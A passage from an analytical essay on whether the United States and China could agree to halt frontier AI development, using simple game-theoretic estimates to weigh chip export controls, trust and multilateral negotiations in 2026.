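Beijing's suspicion of a slowdown has some basis. If both countries stopped on the same day, the United States would keep its better models and larger stock of chips. The KU Leuven model, adapted to a true halt, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the frozen lead cuts the value of the halt to China from 0.5 to 0.3, where a safe victory is worth 1. China would then keep the halt only if a catastrophe were at least 3.67 times as bad as a safe victory is good, up from 2.33 times. But in the earlier example, where the laggard has only a 12 percent chance of winning, an open race is worth at most about 0.1 to the laggard. China would therefore still prefer the unequal halt to the race, though it would be more tempted to cheat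 than under an equal one.

Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese government sees several AI races rather than one, and that it concentrates on spreading AI through manufacturing, robotics and the rest of the economy. If he is right, China would lose little from a ban on superintelligence alone, and Beijing could embarrass Washington by proposing one. It has not done so, perhaps because it wants to keep the option of building superintelligence, because the limits on chips needed to enforce a ban would also hurt its factories, or because it doesn't think anyone is close enough for a ban to matter.

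### Export controls and trust

On 16 November, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

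Controls make it harder for Beijing to tell what Washington wants. An American government that only feared Chinese cyberattacks would probably impose them, and so would one that wanted permanent supremacy. Suppose Beijing thinks the two equally likely, and expects the defensive government to impose controls 80 percent of the time and the ambitious one 95 percent. Seeing controls would lower its confidence that it faces the defensive government only from 50 to 46 percent, while seeing none would raise it to 80 percent. So by keeping the controls, Washington mainly gives up a chance to reassure China.

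A call to extend the lead is probably more damaging because it states an aim. In September Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" so that they have room to pace AI development. The Chinese foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" disrupt the global governance of AI. Beijing can't be sure that American companies would use a long lead to be careful, as Amodei wants, rather than to win.

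Export controls may also make a treaty harder to check, because they encourage China to make its own chips. Trump said that if the United States won't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". More of the chip supply would then come from factories that foreign inspectors could enter only with Beijing's permission.

The case for the chip controls is strong if no treaty is likely. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier to defend the country against attacks by Chinese models. The controls also seem to be partly working. Remler says that leaders of China's top laboratories complain about a shortage of computing power and that some doubt they will ever catch up. Fewer chips in China would also slow any secret project there, giving other countries more time to find it.

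Relaxing the controls might not win much trust either. Washington allows licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, but according to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few because they want to build their own. American officials also regret past agreements. The Los Angeles Times reports that they now believe China's entry into the World Trade Organization and a cybersecurity deal under Barack Obama put American companies at a disadvantage.

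Controls can give Beijing more reason to want a halt by making it less likely to win a race, but they give Washington less reason to want one. In the KU Leuven example, the leader prefers an open race to a halt if the harm from a catastrophe is below 1.66, and doubling its lead raises that threshold to 2.23. Controls therefore work as leverage only if the United States would still trade away a larger lead. Offering to relax them in exchange for inspections would help show that it would, and would give China something for accepting an unequal halt.

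### Negotiations among many countries

The United States opposed binding limits on military AI the day after Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding. At the Geneva conference on autonomous weapons, 128 states agreed on 21 November to work towards an accord by 2028 but did not decide whether it would be binding, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Washington was thus willing to endorse human control in principle but not to promise it would become law.

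The report does not list China among the opponents, but China has also kept its options open. Its 2018 paper to the same forum defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that, among other things, nobody can switch off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban using this definition would constrain very little.

Broader declarations have not constrained the United States or China either. Both signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, which warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement and the United States did not.

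At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, according to Anthony Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Security Council the next day and asked for common standards for testing models. Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the calls for pacing but wanted every country to halt development of the most dangerous capabilities.

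At the Bridgetown summit on AI safety, which the UN held with Barbados late in the year, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", not a binding moratorium. He said the aim was not to stop innovation, dpa-AFX reported. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said 18 heads of state and government had signed a Paris Call for AI Security. He went further than Guterres in arguing that companies should have to accept its principles before they could sell in those countries' markets. That would give smaller countries some power over American and Chinese companies, but only if they were willing to turn away products their citizens wanted.

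### Which game the governments think they are playing

The agreements so far are poor evidence that the two powers see a trust dilemma, because each side would probably do most of what the agreements require anyway. Neither government wants a machine to start a war without its approval, and each would want to hear about a rogue AI agent before it reaches its hospitals. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommends building on this kind of self-interest through "AI safety in parallel," in which each country reduces risks for its own sake, regardless of what the other does. That could prevent accidents, but it could not sustain a halt, because each side would accept one only if the other did too.

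The refusals fit a prisoner's dilemma better. Trump talks about winning, and Aalok Mehta of CSIS said in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on AI governance, because they thought the winner would take everything. Julian Gewirtz and Sheehan conclude in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026) that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss.

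The refusals would also fit a trust dilemma, in which neither side trusts the other. A Chinese government that wanted a mutual halt but expected America to cheat would still reject a slowdown and call it a trap, and an American government in the same position would still try to stay ahead. Public statements don't show which explanation is right, because leaders have reasons to sound determined either way.

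If one government publicly offered to stop large training runs once inspectors could confirm that the other had stopped, the reply would show whether mistrust was the main obstacle. Neither has made such an offer, though Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.
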